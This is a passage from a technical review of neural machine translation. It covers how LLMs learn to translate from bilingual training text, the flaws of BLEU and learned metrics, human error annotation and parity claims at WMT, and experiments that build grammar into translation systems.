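Later work weakened the case that such networks learn an interlingua on their own. *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) found that sharing one network between languages is not enough for it to generalise to new pairs. With an added training term that pushes the encodings of different languages to be alike, zero-shot translation between French and German matched translation through English. *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation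 via Ignoring Spurious Correlations* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced the failures to a link between the source language and the output language. If Portuguese input has always led to English output in training, the network can learn that pattern instead of following the marker. Fixing this gained between 4 and 22 BLEU points. *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (Qu, Ding and Watanabe, 2024) concluded that the encoder moves a sentence into the region of the target language, not a neutral one. Zero-shot translation was therefore a weaker example for Hansen and colleagues' purposes than it seemed in 2017.

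### How large language models translate

A large language model (LLM) is trained to maximise the sum of log *p*(token | all earlier tokens) over ordinary text. It has no separate encoder, and its training objective has no source sentence. To get a translation, a user writes something like "French: la maison bleue" and then "English:", and the model continues the text. The French words are now earlier tokens, so the attention that links each position to the preceding text replaces the 2017 Transformer's link from decoder to encoder.

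Much of a large language model's ability to translate comes from translations that happen to be in its training text. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in the training data of PaLM, a Google model whose builders had not deliberately included any. One of the most frequent formats was the language name followed by a colon, which is why a prompt in that format works.

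Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran the cleanest test of how much these documents matter. They trained small models from scratch, with and without the 2% of documents that contain two languages:

| Training text | Average BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| Only translated documents put back | 20.2 |
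| Only documents that mix languages without translating put back | 12.4 |

Shao and colleagues found that a model trained without bilingual documents produced German less than half the time when asked for it, and mostly repeated the English. They also read 100 of its German translations, which usually kept who does what but lost when, why and how. "Immediately" disappeared from one sentence, and "his kids" became "his family" in another. So these models learned a kind of gist from separate texts in each language, but needed translated pairs to get the exact words. However, their models had only 1.35 billion parameters, and Briakou and colleagues found that removing translations has less effect as models grow, with a loss of 7.4 BLEU points at 1 billion parameters and 2 or 3 at 8 billion.

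The timing of translated text also matters. In the experiments of *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that saw translated text only at the start of training later completely lost the ability to translate. In a more successful method from *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026), the model first trains on sequences that each join a document to its translation, then on ordinary text. This improved both translation and general language understanding without increasing the total amount of training. The training objective is still next-token prediction, so the designers influence translation only through the choice of text.

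What happens inside the model is less certain. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue that an LLM translates by converting the source text into general-purpose features and generating the target text from them, mostly with the same mechanisms it uses when working in a single language. They give three kinds of evidence.

- One number for each source language and one for each target language predict about 90% of the variation in BLEU between language pairs. Hardly anything depends on the particular pair.
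- Disabling the ten attention heads that contribute most to correct translations hurts BLEU about twice as much as disabling random heads, and it also makes the model worse at answering multiple-choice questions within one language.
- Extra training on Xhosa, with no translations, raised the Xhosa-to-English score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 16.8 to 24.8. Training on Xhosa–English pairs raised it to 24.9.

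The third result is the most striking, and it fits with Shao and colleagues' if the model had already learned how translation works from translated text in other languages. Brinton and colleagues allow for this, since their claim is only about fully trained models. The first result is weaker because BLEU tends to be lower for target languages with many word forms, whatever the source language. The same pattern would also appear if the model converted everything to something like English as an intermediate step.

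There is some evidence that language models translate words through an intermediate representation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, had Llama 2 translate single words and found that fewer than 5% of its attention heads mattered much. Some of these attended mainly to the source word and others to cues such as the name of the target language. When the model translated "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, the vectors in its middle layers were closer to the English word than to any other. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) reports instead that the model represents concepts separately from any language, based on experiments that swap internal vectors between word-translation prompts. Both could be true if the language-neutral vectors lie nearest to English, the language of most of the training text. Experiments on single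 words cannot show how a model carries relations between words from one language to another.

Some parts of the model only start the task. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 45 internal features of a small Gemma model that are active when it has to translate. Doubling the strength of one of them cut unfaithful outputs, such as answers in the wrong language, from 19% to 10% for English to Chinese, and also helped with Japanese, Russian and Arabic. The lack of such features would explain why Shao and colleagues' models so often repeated the English.

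### What the architecture assumes

A Transformer, whether a dedicated translator or an LLM, has the following assumptions built in:

- Text consists of discrete tokens from a fixed list.
- The order of tokens matters. Attention on its own ignores order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a vector to each token that encodes its position. Without it, the encoder would compute the same six vectors for "The doctor the lawyer helped left" and "The lawyer the doctor helped left", and the translations would be identical.
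- Any position can draw on any other (in a decoder, any earlier one), however far away, and the strength of the link depends on what is in the two positions.
- The same computation applies at every position. What the network learns about "dogs" at the start of a sentence is therefore available, at least in part, when "dogs" comes at the end.

None of these is specific to English, or even to language. Bengio and colleagues mention Transformers that detect objects in images and solve differential equations.

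### Whether attention is built-in structure

Some would say that attention is built-in structure. A syntax tree and a set of attention weights both link words to other words, and Bengio and colleagues describe attention as able to treat its inputs as a graph. Attention also assumes, correctly, that a word often depends on a few particular words that may be far away. "Helped" takes "doctor" as its object, and the intervening words "the lawyer" should not interfere with that link. The change of architecture raised the translation score from 17.8 to 26.8 without more data, which supports Marcus's argument, drawn from LeCun's own convolutional networks, that a well-chosen constraint makes learning more efficient.

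However, attention does not specify which words belong together. A tree that links each word of the doctor sentence to the word it depends on needs five links. The encoder of the original Transformer has 48 heads, each with 36 weights for those six words, and any of these weights can be large. The network can represent the right tree, a wrong tree or no tree, and the links have no labels such as "object". The design allows the network to represent relations between words, but which relations it represents depends on training.

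The second view fits the definition of linguistic structure better. Grammar allows some groupings and excludes others, while attention excludes nothing in the source sentence. An earlier form of attention, used to generate handwriting, could only move forward through its input. Bahdanau and colleagues rejected that constraint for translation, where words often change places. Attention is also not strictly necessary. A 2014 network without it came close to the phrase-based systems of the time on English to French, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had this older type of network in mind when they doubted the need for symbolic expressions.

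The claim about design therefore holds, but it does not mean that the model makes no assumptions about language. Designers do not have to specify how words are related, although it helps a great deal to build in a way for the model to relate them easily.

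## How good machine translation is and what its scores reward

How much it means to say that neural networks translate well depends on how the translations were tested. When LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called their naive system competitive in 2015, their evidence was mostly BLEU scores, and a translation can get a respectable BLEU score while reversing who did what. Researchers have since moved to metrics that learn from human ratings and to evaluations in which professionals mark errors. These tests are much better, though each misses some kinds of error.

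### BLEU and a reversed sentence

Researchers at IBM published BLEU in 2002. It compares a translation with one that a person made, the reference. For each length *n* from one to four words, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the translation's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as the reference contains it, so repeating "the" earns nothing extra. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty if the translation is too short:

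$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\left(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *c* is the length of the translation and *r* the length of the reference. The result lies between 0 and 1, and people usually multiply it by 100.

Suppose the reference is "the lawyer helped the doctor yesterday in the office". One system reverses the roles, and another produces a correct paraphrase:

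| Shared sequences | "the doctor helped the lawyer yesterday in the office" | "yesterday the lawyer assisted the doctor at the office" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One word | 9/9 | 7/9 |
| Two words | 6/8 | 3/8 |
| Three words | 2/7 | 0/7 |
| Four words | 1/6 | 0/6 |
| BLEU | 0.43 | 0 |

The paraphrase and the reversed sentence both have nine words, like the reference, so there is no length penalty. The paraphrase scores 0 because a single zero fraction makes the whole product zero. A common fix, smoothing, adds one to the top and bottom of every fraction after the first. The paraphrase then scores 0.28 and the reversed sentence 0.54, so the wrong translation still scores nearly twice as high as the correct one.

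IBM's researchers meant BLEU for whole test sets, where it pools the counts from all sentences and zeros rarely occur. But pooling also means that a reversal barely changes the score. Take a test set of 100 sentences like this one, all identical to their references except one. If that one reverses lawyer and doctor, a serious error, the score drops from 100 to about 99.55. If it instead has "assisted" for "helped", a harmless synonym, the score drops almost as much, to about 99.68.

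This matters for the scores that first made neural translation famous. When attention raised Bahdanau and colleagues' score from 17.8 to 26.8, their system was producing many more of the reference's words and phrases. That is good evidence that the translations improved, since bad translations usually get the words wrong too, but it is weak evidence about whether they correctly convey who helped whom.

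### Metrics that learn from human ratings

Newer metrics are themselves neural networks. Developers further train a language model on translations that people have rated, so that it predicts the rating. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, explain that this removes the main flaw of word matching, which penalises correct translations for departing from the reference. Some, such as MetricX, have versions that need no reference and compare the translation directly with the source.

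Automatic metrics do detect crude failures. In a test reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the metric CometKiwi gave average scores of 0.55 to human translations, 0.38 to the first halves of the same translations, and 0.23 to untranslated source text.

Other failures can still score well. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a system that was supposed to translate English film dialogue into Kazakh but produced fluent Russian. On MetricX, which runs from 0 (best) to 25, the Russian text scored 1.65 and the best Kazakh candidate scored 2.58. The Russian text also came first on the two other metrics. It would convey the gist to someone who reads Russian, but it is useless as a Kazakh translation.

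A metric also becomes less reliable once developers train systems to score well on it. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on the scores of two automatic evaluators, and it came first for all but one of the language pairs in the automatic ranking at WMT25, the 2025 round of the field's yearly competition. Kocmi and colleagues report that human annotators placed it fifth for Icelandic and between eighth and twelfth for Japanese, and gave it 3.2 points out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic.

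The worst result for learned metrics comes from the 2026 competition. *In the Blind* compared MetricX with human scores for seven families of models and found almost no rank correlation (0.07). MetricX rated Google's open model TranslateGemma highest, but people gave its translations 54 out of 100, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5 and 81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People had scored each family only on the documents where an automatic selector had picked its translation, which favors documents that the metrics overrate. But the documents were about equally hard, since Gemini's competition entry scored about the same on both groups of documents.

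*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tests how metrics respond to errors in the reference by scoring the same machine translation against a correct reference and a corrupted copy. When the corruption added or removed a negation, the two strongest learned metrics wrongly scored the translation higher against the corrupted copy only 4% and 7% of the time. When it swapped a name, for instance replacing a painter with Pablo Picasso, they did so 23% and 27% of the time. The name results need some caution because the language model that made the changes probably rewrote more than the names. Swapping a name should reduce the overlap with the translation, yet chrF, a simple metric that counts shared character sequences, gave the corrupted reference the higher score 98% of the time, by 43 points on average. The experiment also corrupts references, so it is only indirect evidence of how often a metric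 would miss the same error in a translation.

### People marking errors

In the two main methods of human evaluation, annotators read the source and the translation and highlight each error. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they also give each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then computes the score. Almaghout and colleagues give the usual weights as 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark only the severity of each error and then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

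Either method would rank the two office sentences correctly. Under MQM, the reversed one gets 5 penalty points for a major mistranslation, and the paraphrase gets none. But five slightly awkward word choices also add up to 5 points, so the total does not show whether a system gets relations wrong or just produces stiff prose.

Annotators also overlook a lot and often disagree. On data with three independent rounds of MQM annotation, Almaghout and colleagues found that the errors two people marked overlapped with an F1 of at most 0.51, where 1 would mean they had marked the same errors. The overlap was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. People hardly ever agreed on which passages had no errors (0.10).

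Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, asked how much the competition's annotators miss. They had expert linguists mark 600 English–Russian translations and compared the results with the annotations from the competition:

| Who marked the errors | Share of the experts' errors found | Share of their serious errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another expert | 47% | 65% |
| Competition annotators | 12% | 27% |
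| Three language models, with results merged by a fourth step | 60% | 82% |

About 62% of the errors the competition annotators marked matched one the experts had marked, so the annotators were careful but far from thorough. Published scores therefore probably make translations look better than they are. It is unclear whether this helps machines or human translators more. Annotators can easily overlook machine errors in fluent sentences, but they may also miss human translators' errors.

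By late 2026, a well-designed combination of language models found more errors than an additional expert did, with about the same rate of false alarms (last row). This was a large improvement on the learned metrics of a few years earlier, and the combination cost about a twentieth as much as an expert. The detailed results cover only one language pair, though the design choices also held up on five others.

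### The parity claims of 2016 to 2018

The first claims that machines translate as well as humans were based on much weaker tests. In 2016 Google subtitled the paper on its neural system "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation" and reported that the system made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based one, according to human raters who looked at isolated, simple sentences. In March 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced "human parity" for news translated from Chinese into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences, and their scores showed no statistically significant difference between Microsoft's system and professional translators.

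Two groups reexamined the Microsoft result within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to choose between the machine's version and the human one. The translators had no clear preference on accuracy when they saw one sentence at a time, but they preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents. Judging single sentences hides errors such as translating the same name in two different ways. Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that half of the Chinese test text had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translators were clearly better.

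So the 2018 claim was true only of an easy test, not of translation in general. The competition's organisers acted on both criticisms. For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues used only texts originally written in the source language and presented them as whole documents.

### WMT25: level with professionals in many languages

They also made the test harder on purpose. A model estimated how difficult each text would be to translate, and the organisers kept the hardest ones for three of the domains: news, social media and speech. Professional annotators then scored translations for 16 language pairs, mostly by ESA, with two scores for each passage in those pairs. The results for some of the pairs with English as the source were:

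| English into | Best machine | Human translator | Claude 4 | Annotator agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | 75.9 | 0.36 |
| Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | 86.9 | 0.23 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 0.28 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 0.53 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.69 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 | 83.2 | 0.85 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 0.17 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each language had different annotators. Agreement is the correlation between annotators on passages they all scored.

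Human translations were in the top group for 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. For the other nine, the best machine, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the human translator, meaning one professional working on an ordinary job. Kocmi and colleagues note that these human translations do not go through the checks that a sworn or published translation would. The Russian one seems to have been rather weak, since nine machines scored higher.

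Languages with little training text show a different pattern. Icelandic is the clearest case, because annotators agreed fairly well and scored the best machine translation ten points below the human one. Other strong systems also fell much further behind the best one in Icelandic, where Claude 4 scored 47.8, compared with 90.0 in Serbian. In Bhojpuri, though, the best machine did very well. In Maasai, annotators disagreed with each other and scored the human translation below 10, so those scores provide no evidence of parity and little evidence of anything else.

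Literary texts got the highest scores of any domain, partly because the organisers had not selected them for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues suggest the scores were also high because an annotator can give full marks to a translation that has no identifiable errors, even if it loses the author's voice.

### WMT26 and the argument over human references

The call for participation in the 2026 competition, WMT26, listed 23 language pairs, including translation from English into Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian (WMT, 2026). The organisers planned to have people evaluate every serious entry, whereas earlier editions had used automatic scores to drop the weakest. They encouraged human translators to start from a machine draft and correct it (post-editing), and provided no human translation for many pairs. Some teams still build linguistic knowledge into their systems for the smallest languages.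 For example, the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a system for Northern Sámi made from dictionaries and translation rules.

*In the Blind* recomputed the released scores for 16 of the pairs, and human translation from scratch came first. Post-edited human translation came second when documents were weighted equally and eighth when passages were. Human translations exist for only six of those pairs, and people scored different systems on different documents, so the overall ranking is a rough guide.

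A better comparison measures human and machine translations against the same baseline. *In the Blind* had entered "pseudo-references", machine translations that its software picked to stand in for human ones. On identical passages, human translation from scratch beat these by 5.7 points. The six strongest machine systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, beat them by an average of 5.9 points across all 16 pairs. By document, the leads were 11.3 and 11.4. The human and machine figures come from different sets of passages, but they suggest that in 2026 the best systems were about level with professionals working from scratch, and that the human first place reflects a small lead, if any.

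Translation into smaller languages was better than results from a year earlier would suggest. The pseudo-references for Armenian came almost entirely from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and scored only 1.2 points below the six strongest systems. There was no human translation into Armenian or Kazakh for comparison. Smaller open models remained unreliable. One, HY-MT1.5, wrote 188 of its Armenian documents and 187 of its Kazakh ones in the wrong script.

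Kim and colleagues argue in *REBEAL* that human references are no longer the best translations available. In competitions with MQM annotation, the human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 it placed between second and ninth for all three pairs. Between 19% and 87% of reference passages contained at least one marked error.

This shows that a reference translation is not a safe gold standard, which matters a lot for BLEU. It is much weaker evidence that machines now translate better than people. The trend rests on three language pairs in 2024, all with plenty of training text. In 2025 the human translation ranked first in six of fifteen pairs, and in 2026 human translation from scratch ranked first. Differences in skill between individual translators probably explain a good part of the variation.

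The method of evaluation also affects the ranking. An automatic judge based on a language model, which Kim and colleagues entered in 2026, gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations from scratch 13.3. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests that the judge may reward polish, or that it may penalise translators who depart freely from the structure of the source. The human scores, which put translation from scratch first, support the second explanation. This bias would make machine translation look better than it is, because machine translations tend to stay close to the source.

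### How far past gist

Results from WMT25 allow a rough estimate of how often translations could be getting relations wrong. The English passages averaged about seven sentences. Annotators marked 0.2 major errors per passage for Japanese and 0.9 for Russian, or about one in 36 sentences for Japanese and one in 8 for Russian. These figures are averages over strong and weak systems, and the best systems make fewer errors. If annotators miss serious errors as often as Popov and colleagues found, the true rates could be more than twice as high.

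Only some of these errors concern who did what to whom. Others are wrong terms, omissions or the wrong level of formality. *In the Blind* reports that the category field is empty for all 561,481 marked errors in the WMT26 release, so the release does not show which errors are of which kind. Separating them requires test sentences written for one phenomenon at a time.

BLEU therefore measures little beyond gist and wording, and a translation can score high even if it reverses who did what to whom. Learned metrics respond to meaning, but too unevenly to show whether a system has got such relations right. Human annotators do count these errors, though they miss many and mix them with other kinds. Judged by their marking, the best systems of 2026 convey far more than the gist for languages with plenty of text, and are about as good as an ordinary professional translator. For Icelandic and Estonian,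 the best system of 2025 conveyed more than the gist but was worse than a professional, and for Maasai nobody has shown that a system conveys even the gist.

This makes the first premise of the argument from translation success much stronger than it was in 2015, and makes it less plausible that these systems ignore relations altogether. A system that often confused the lawyer with the doctor would have trouble matching a professional over whole documents.

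## What happens when a translation system is given grammar

The obstacle claim is that explicit structure makes a translation system worse. If that is true, a network given grammar should score lower than the same network trained on the same data without it. From 2016 on, several groups ran this comparison, most of them hoping that grammar would help.

### Ways of adding grammar

The smallest change is to attach grammatical labels to the source words. In *Linguistic Input Features Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Haddow (2016) ran a parser, a program that analyses sentences grammatically, over the source text. They then gave the network each word's base form, part of speech and grammatical relation, such as subject or object. Each label had its own learned vector. To keep the comparison fair, they kept the total length of each word's vector, including its labels, at the usual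 500 numbers. Without the labels, the network had translated "close" in "We thought a win like this might be close" as *schließen*, the German verb for closing a door. With them, it translated the word correctly as *nah*.

Part-of-speech labels helped more than labels for grammatical relations. On the 2016 English–German test, part-of-speech labels alone raised the BLEU score from 27.8 to 28.9. Labels for grammatical relations alone raised it to 28.0, a gain that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from identifying the part of speech of words like "close", and little from identifying how words relate to each other.

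A more ambitious method builds the parse tree into the encoder. Eriguchi, Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2016), in *Tree-to-Sequence Attentional Neural Machine Translation*, did this for English to Japanese. Their encoder first computes a vector for each word in the ordinary way, then follows the tree upwards, computing a vector for each phrase from the vectors of its two parts. A sentence of *n* words gets *n* word vectors and *n* − 1 phrase vectors, and the decoder can attend to any of them. Attending to phrases suits English and Japanese because their words often do not match one to one. For example, Japanese has a single word for "green tea", and "a cup of" may have no counterpart in the translation.

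Aharoni and Goldberg (2017), in *Towards String-to-Tree Neural Machine Translation*, put the tree on the other side. They left the network alone and changed only its training data, so that it learned to produce English sentences with their brackets. For *Jane hatte eine Katze* the target was:

```
(S (NP Jane) (VP had (NP a cat)) .)
```

The network with trees produced well-formed trees for 5,970 of 6,003 test sentences, and it rearranged the German word order more than the plain network did. In one of Aharoni and Goldberg's examples, a German sentence reports that Ukraine had warned about Russia cutting off Europe's gas. The plain network wrote that Ukraine "had been warned", which makes Ukraine the receiver of the warning instead of the giver. The network with trees got it right. Aharoni and Goldberg picked such examples to illustrate improvements, so they do not show how common the improvement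 was. Crowd workers who compared 500 sentences preferred the version with trees 186 times and the plain one 154 times. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur roughly one time in ten.

Bastings, Titov and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Convolutional Encoders for Syntax-aware Neural Machine Translation*, worried that earlier methods constrained the network too much. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, and added layers in which every word's vector receives information from its neighbours in the tree. In "The monkey eats a banana", one layer passes information between "monkey" and "eats", and a second lets information from "banana" reach "monkey" through "eats". Each link has a gate, a learned number that can shrink its contribution to almost nothing, so the network can discount links that the parser got wrong.

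They tried this on three encoders. The simplest represented only each word and its position, and adding the links raised its English-to-German score by 2.7 BLEU points. The other two already combined each word with its context, and the links raised their scores by 1.1 and 1.2 points. The parser helped most when the encoder on its own captured the least about how words combine.

Thrush (2020), in *Compositional Neural Machine Translation by Removing the Lexicon from Syntax*, divided the work of translation between two parts of the network, without supplying parse trees. One part, the lexicon unit, scores possible target words for each source word separately, without access to word order. The rest of the network processes the sentence in order. A training penalty reduces how much it stores of what the lexicon unit already covers, which should leave it mostly with syntax.

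Thrush then damaged each part in turn. For "I ate some fish", a network with a damaged lexicon unit produced a Chinese sentence with a similar pattern but the wrong content. With the other part damaged, it produced the characters for "eat" and "I" but no sentence. The separation was only partial, as Thrush says in the published abstract. The lexicon unit alone accounted for 1.45 of the 1.76 points gained in the score, and the penalty that enforces the separation added only 0.31. Since the plain network had no attention, the lexicon unit may have helped mainly by giving the decoder direct access to the source words.

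The table compares systems with and without their added structure, on the same training data:

| Experiment | Languages | Training pairs | BLEU without | BLEU with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sennrich and Haddow, labels | German to English | 4.2 million | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Sennrich and Haddow, labels | English to Romanian | 0.6 million | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| Eriguchi and colleagues, tree in encoder | English to Japanese | 100,000 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
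| Aharoni and Goldberg, tree as output | German to English | 4.5 million | 31.2 | 32.1 |
| Bastings and colleagues, dependency links | English to German | 227,000 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Bastings and colleagues, dependency links | English to German | 4.5 million | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Bastings and colleagues, dependency links | English to Czech | 181,000 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Thrush, separate lexicon | English to Mandarin | 18,205 | 10.0 | 11.7 |

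Adding grammar raised the score in every row of the table, but only slightly compared with the nine points that attention had added to Bahdanau and colleagues' score. Some of the gains from grammar may be partly luck. Aharoni and Goldberg's system gained 0.9 points on the 2016 test set shown in the table but almost nothing (27.33 to 27.36) on the 2015 one.

### Trees without grammar

A network that follows a parse tree has information about grammar, but it also combines words in a different order and over different distances than a plain network does. To separate these effects, researchers can keep the tree-shaped network and give it trees that have nothing to do with grammar.

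Wang, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *A Tree-based Decoder for Neural Machine Translation*, did this with a decoder that builds a tree and the translation together. Their control was the balanced binary tree, which cuts a sentence in half, then cuts each half in half, and so on. The first cut in "The doctor the lawyer helped left" falls after the second "the", where no grammar would put it. All the translations were into English:

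| What the decoder builds | From Japanese (405,000 pairs) | From German (200,000 pairs) | From Oromo (6,500 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words only (plain network) | 21.1 | 32.3 | 10.9 |
| Parse tree | 21.6 | 31.9 | 11.4 |
| Parse tree with its labels blanked out | 22.7 | 31.2 | 11.4 |
| Dependency tree | 21.4 | 31.2 | 8.4 |
| Balanced binary tree | 23.1 | 32.7 | 13.1 |

The meaningless binary trees scored highest for all three languages. Wang and colleagues trained on two versions of each sentence's tree, which doubled the data and raised scores slightly, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. A better explanation is that sentences of the same length can have parse trees of very different depths, which makes it hard for the decoder to plan the length of its output. Translations made with parse trees were indeed more often too long or too short.

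*On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) ran the same kind of control on the encoder, with ten tasks. One was English-to-Chinese translation, using 1.2 million training pairs and no attention. A network that read the sentence in both directions scored 21.3, one that also followed parse trees scored 22.2, and one with balanced trees scored 22.3. The highest score, 23.1, came from a tree that joins the last two words, then adds the word before them, and continues to the start of the sentence.

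They attributed this to each word's distance from the final vector. In that tree the first words of the source sentence are only a step or two away, so the vector preserves them best, and a decoder that gets the first words wrong has trouble with everything after them. Balanced trees keep every word fairly close to the vector. When Shi and colleagues generated random trees of different depths, scores generally rose as the trees got shallower.

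If trees help mainly by shortening distances, attention should make them largely redundant, since it connects the decoder to every source word in one step. Shi and colleagues make a similar point when they compare attention with a tree even shallower than the balanced one. That redundancy would also explain why trees lost their appeal once the Transformer replaced word-by-word reading.

Still, the controls do not show that grammatical information is worthless. Wang and colleagues also tested an ordinary decoder that produces a grammatical tag before each word to indicate what kinds of phrase the word combines with, and compared real tags with blank ones. In translation from Japanese, real tags scored 22.4 and blank ones 21.3. From German, blank tags did slightly better, 33.1 to 32.8. From Oromo, real tags led by 0.6, about as much as scores varied between training runs. The content of the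 tags mattered for Japanese, whose word order is very different from English, but apparently not for German. Shi and colleagues also do not consider parse trees useless, but suggest that explicit trees may add little because networks trained on a task already pick up some syntax.

### Why most builders stopped

Sennrich and Haddow predicted that their labels would help less as networks became better at learning, and their own results already suggested this. When they added several million synthetic sentence pairs, made by machine-translating ordinary German text into English, the English–German score rose from 27.8 to 33.1. This was nearly nine times the gain from the labels alone, and adding the labels to the synthetic data raised the score by only another 0.1. They suspected that the labels helped less because the baseline was stronger and because the parser had to analyse clumsy machine-translated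 English. But the labels still added a full point on top of the synthetic data from German to English and from English to Romanian.

Using grammar also had practical drawbacks. The systems needed a parser for at least one of the two languages, and most of these groups parsed only the English side. Eriguchi and colleagues trained on ordinary processors because the usual speed-ups from graphics processors are hard to apply to trees, and even their smallest model took about a week to train on the full data. Aharoni and Goldberg's network had to produce brackets as well as words, so its outputs were much longer. Collecting more text was simpler and usually improved a system more. By 2020 Bastings, who had built one of the best-known grammar-based systems, described the field as having moved from grammatical features and trees to the input words alone.

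A few groups have continued to build grammar into translation systems. *Neural Machine Translation with Dynamic Graph Convolutional Decoder* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports consistent gains on five benchmarks from a system that takes a grammatical graph of the source sentence and generates one for the translation. In *Top-down string-to-dependency Neural Machine Translation*, Kondo, Sudoh and Matsumoto (2026) built a decoder that grows a dependency tree from the top, starting with the main word's part of speech. The decoder also keeps a list of the steps still needed to finish the tree, which they hoped would help with long sentences.

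Kondo and colleagues' grammar-based decoder scored 34.17 from Romanian to English, and a standard Transformer scored 33.93. They also sorted a second test set by the number of verbs in the source sentence. The Transformer did better on sentences without a verb, and the grammar-based decoder did better on the rest, leading by about a point on sentences with seven verbs. But in five of the seven groups with verbs, its lead was under 0.3 points, which is smaller than the variation in scores between samples of test sentences. The decoder is also an older type of network than the Transformer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the syntax trees. It does show that a grammar-based decoder can keep up with a Transformer on a small scale.

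### A grammar book in the prompt

Large language models made it possible to give a translation system a grammar book written by linguists. In a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, Tanzer and colleagues put a grammar of Kalamang into a model's prompt and asked for translations to and from English. Kalamang is a newly documented language with almost no text online, so a model cannot learn it in training. The models could translate to some extent, which looked like a rare case of linguists' descriptions directly helping a machine.

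But a grammar book contains two kinds of material: explanations of the language, and example sentences with their translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated them by hand and tested each alone with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the output with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the sequences of characters and words that a translation shares with a human one:

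| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Dictionary word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen for each word of the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Without its examples, the book helped less than a word list a ninth as long. Adding the explanations to the examples did not change the score for translation into English, but raised it by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute that gain to vocabulary, since the explanations also contain Kalamang words. Across all their prompts, the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well, and the whole book scored no higher than this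 share would predict. They also trained a small translation network on the book's roughly 1,200 example sentences, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

They repeated the test with two languages that the models had seen in training. The book made almost no difference for Nepali but lowered the scores for Guarani. The score for translation into Guarani was 26.6 without the book, 22.2 with all of it and 19.3 with only the explanations.

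Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and one with its words shuffled, and to label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or function. In both tasks, the best prompt combined the book's examples with a short summary of the language's features, such as its word order, from a linguistic database. It beat the examples alone by a small margin, at most three percentage points in the shuffling task and less than one in the labelling task.

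This is good evidence that Gemini 1.5 Flash made little use of the explanations when it translated, but weaker evidence that explanations cannot help. The grammar was written to describe Kalamang to linguists, not to teach people to speak it. The model was a small one from 2024 that had to find the relevant passages among 100,000 tokens, and models have since become far better at following long written instructions. The score is also based on shared characters, which rewards getting the words right, so it is not surprising that vocabulary explains most of it. A translation that reversed who helped whom would lose few points.

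### What is left of the obstacle claim

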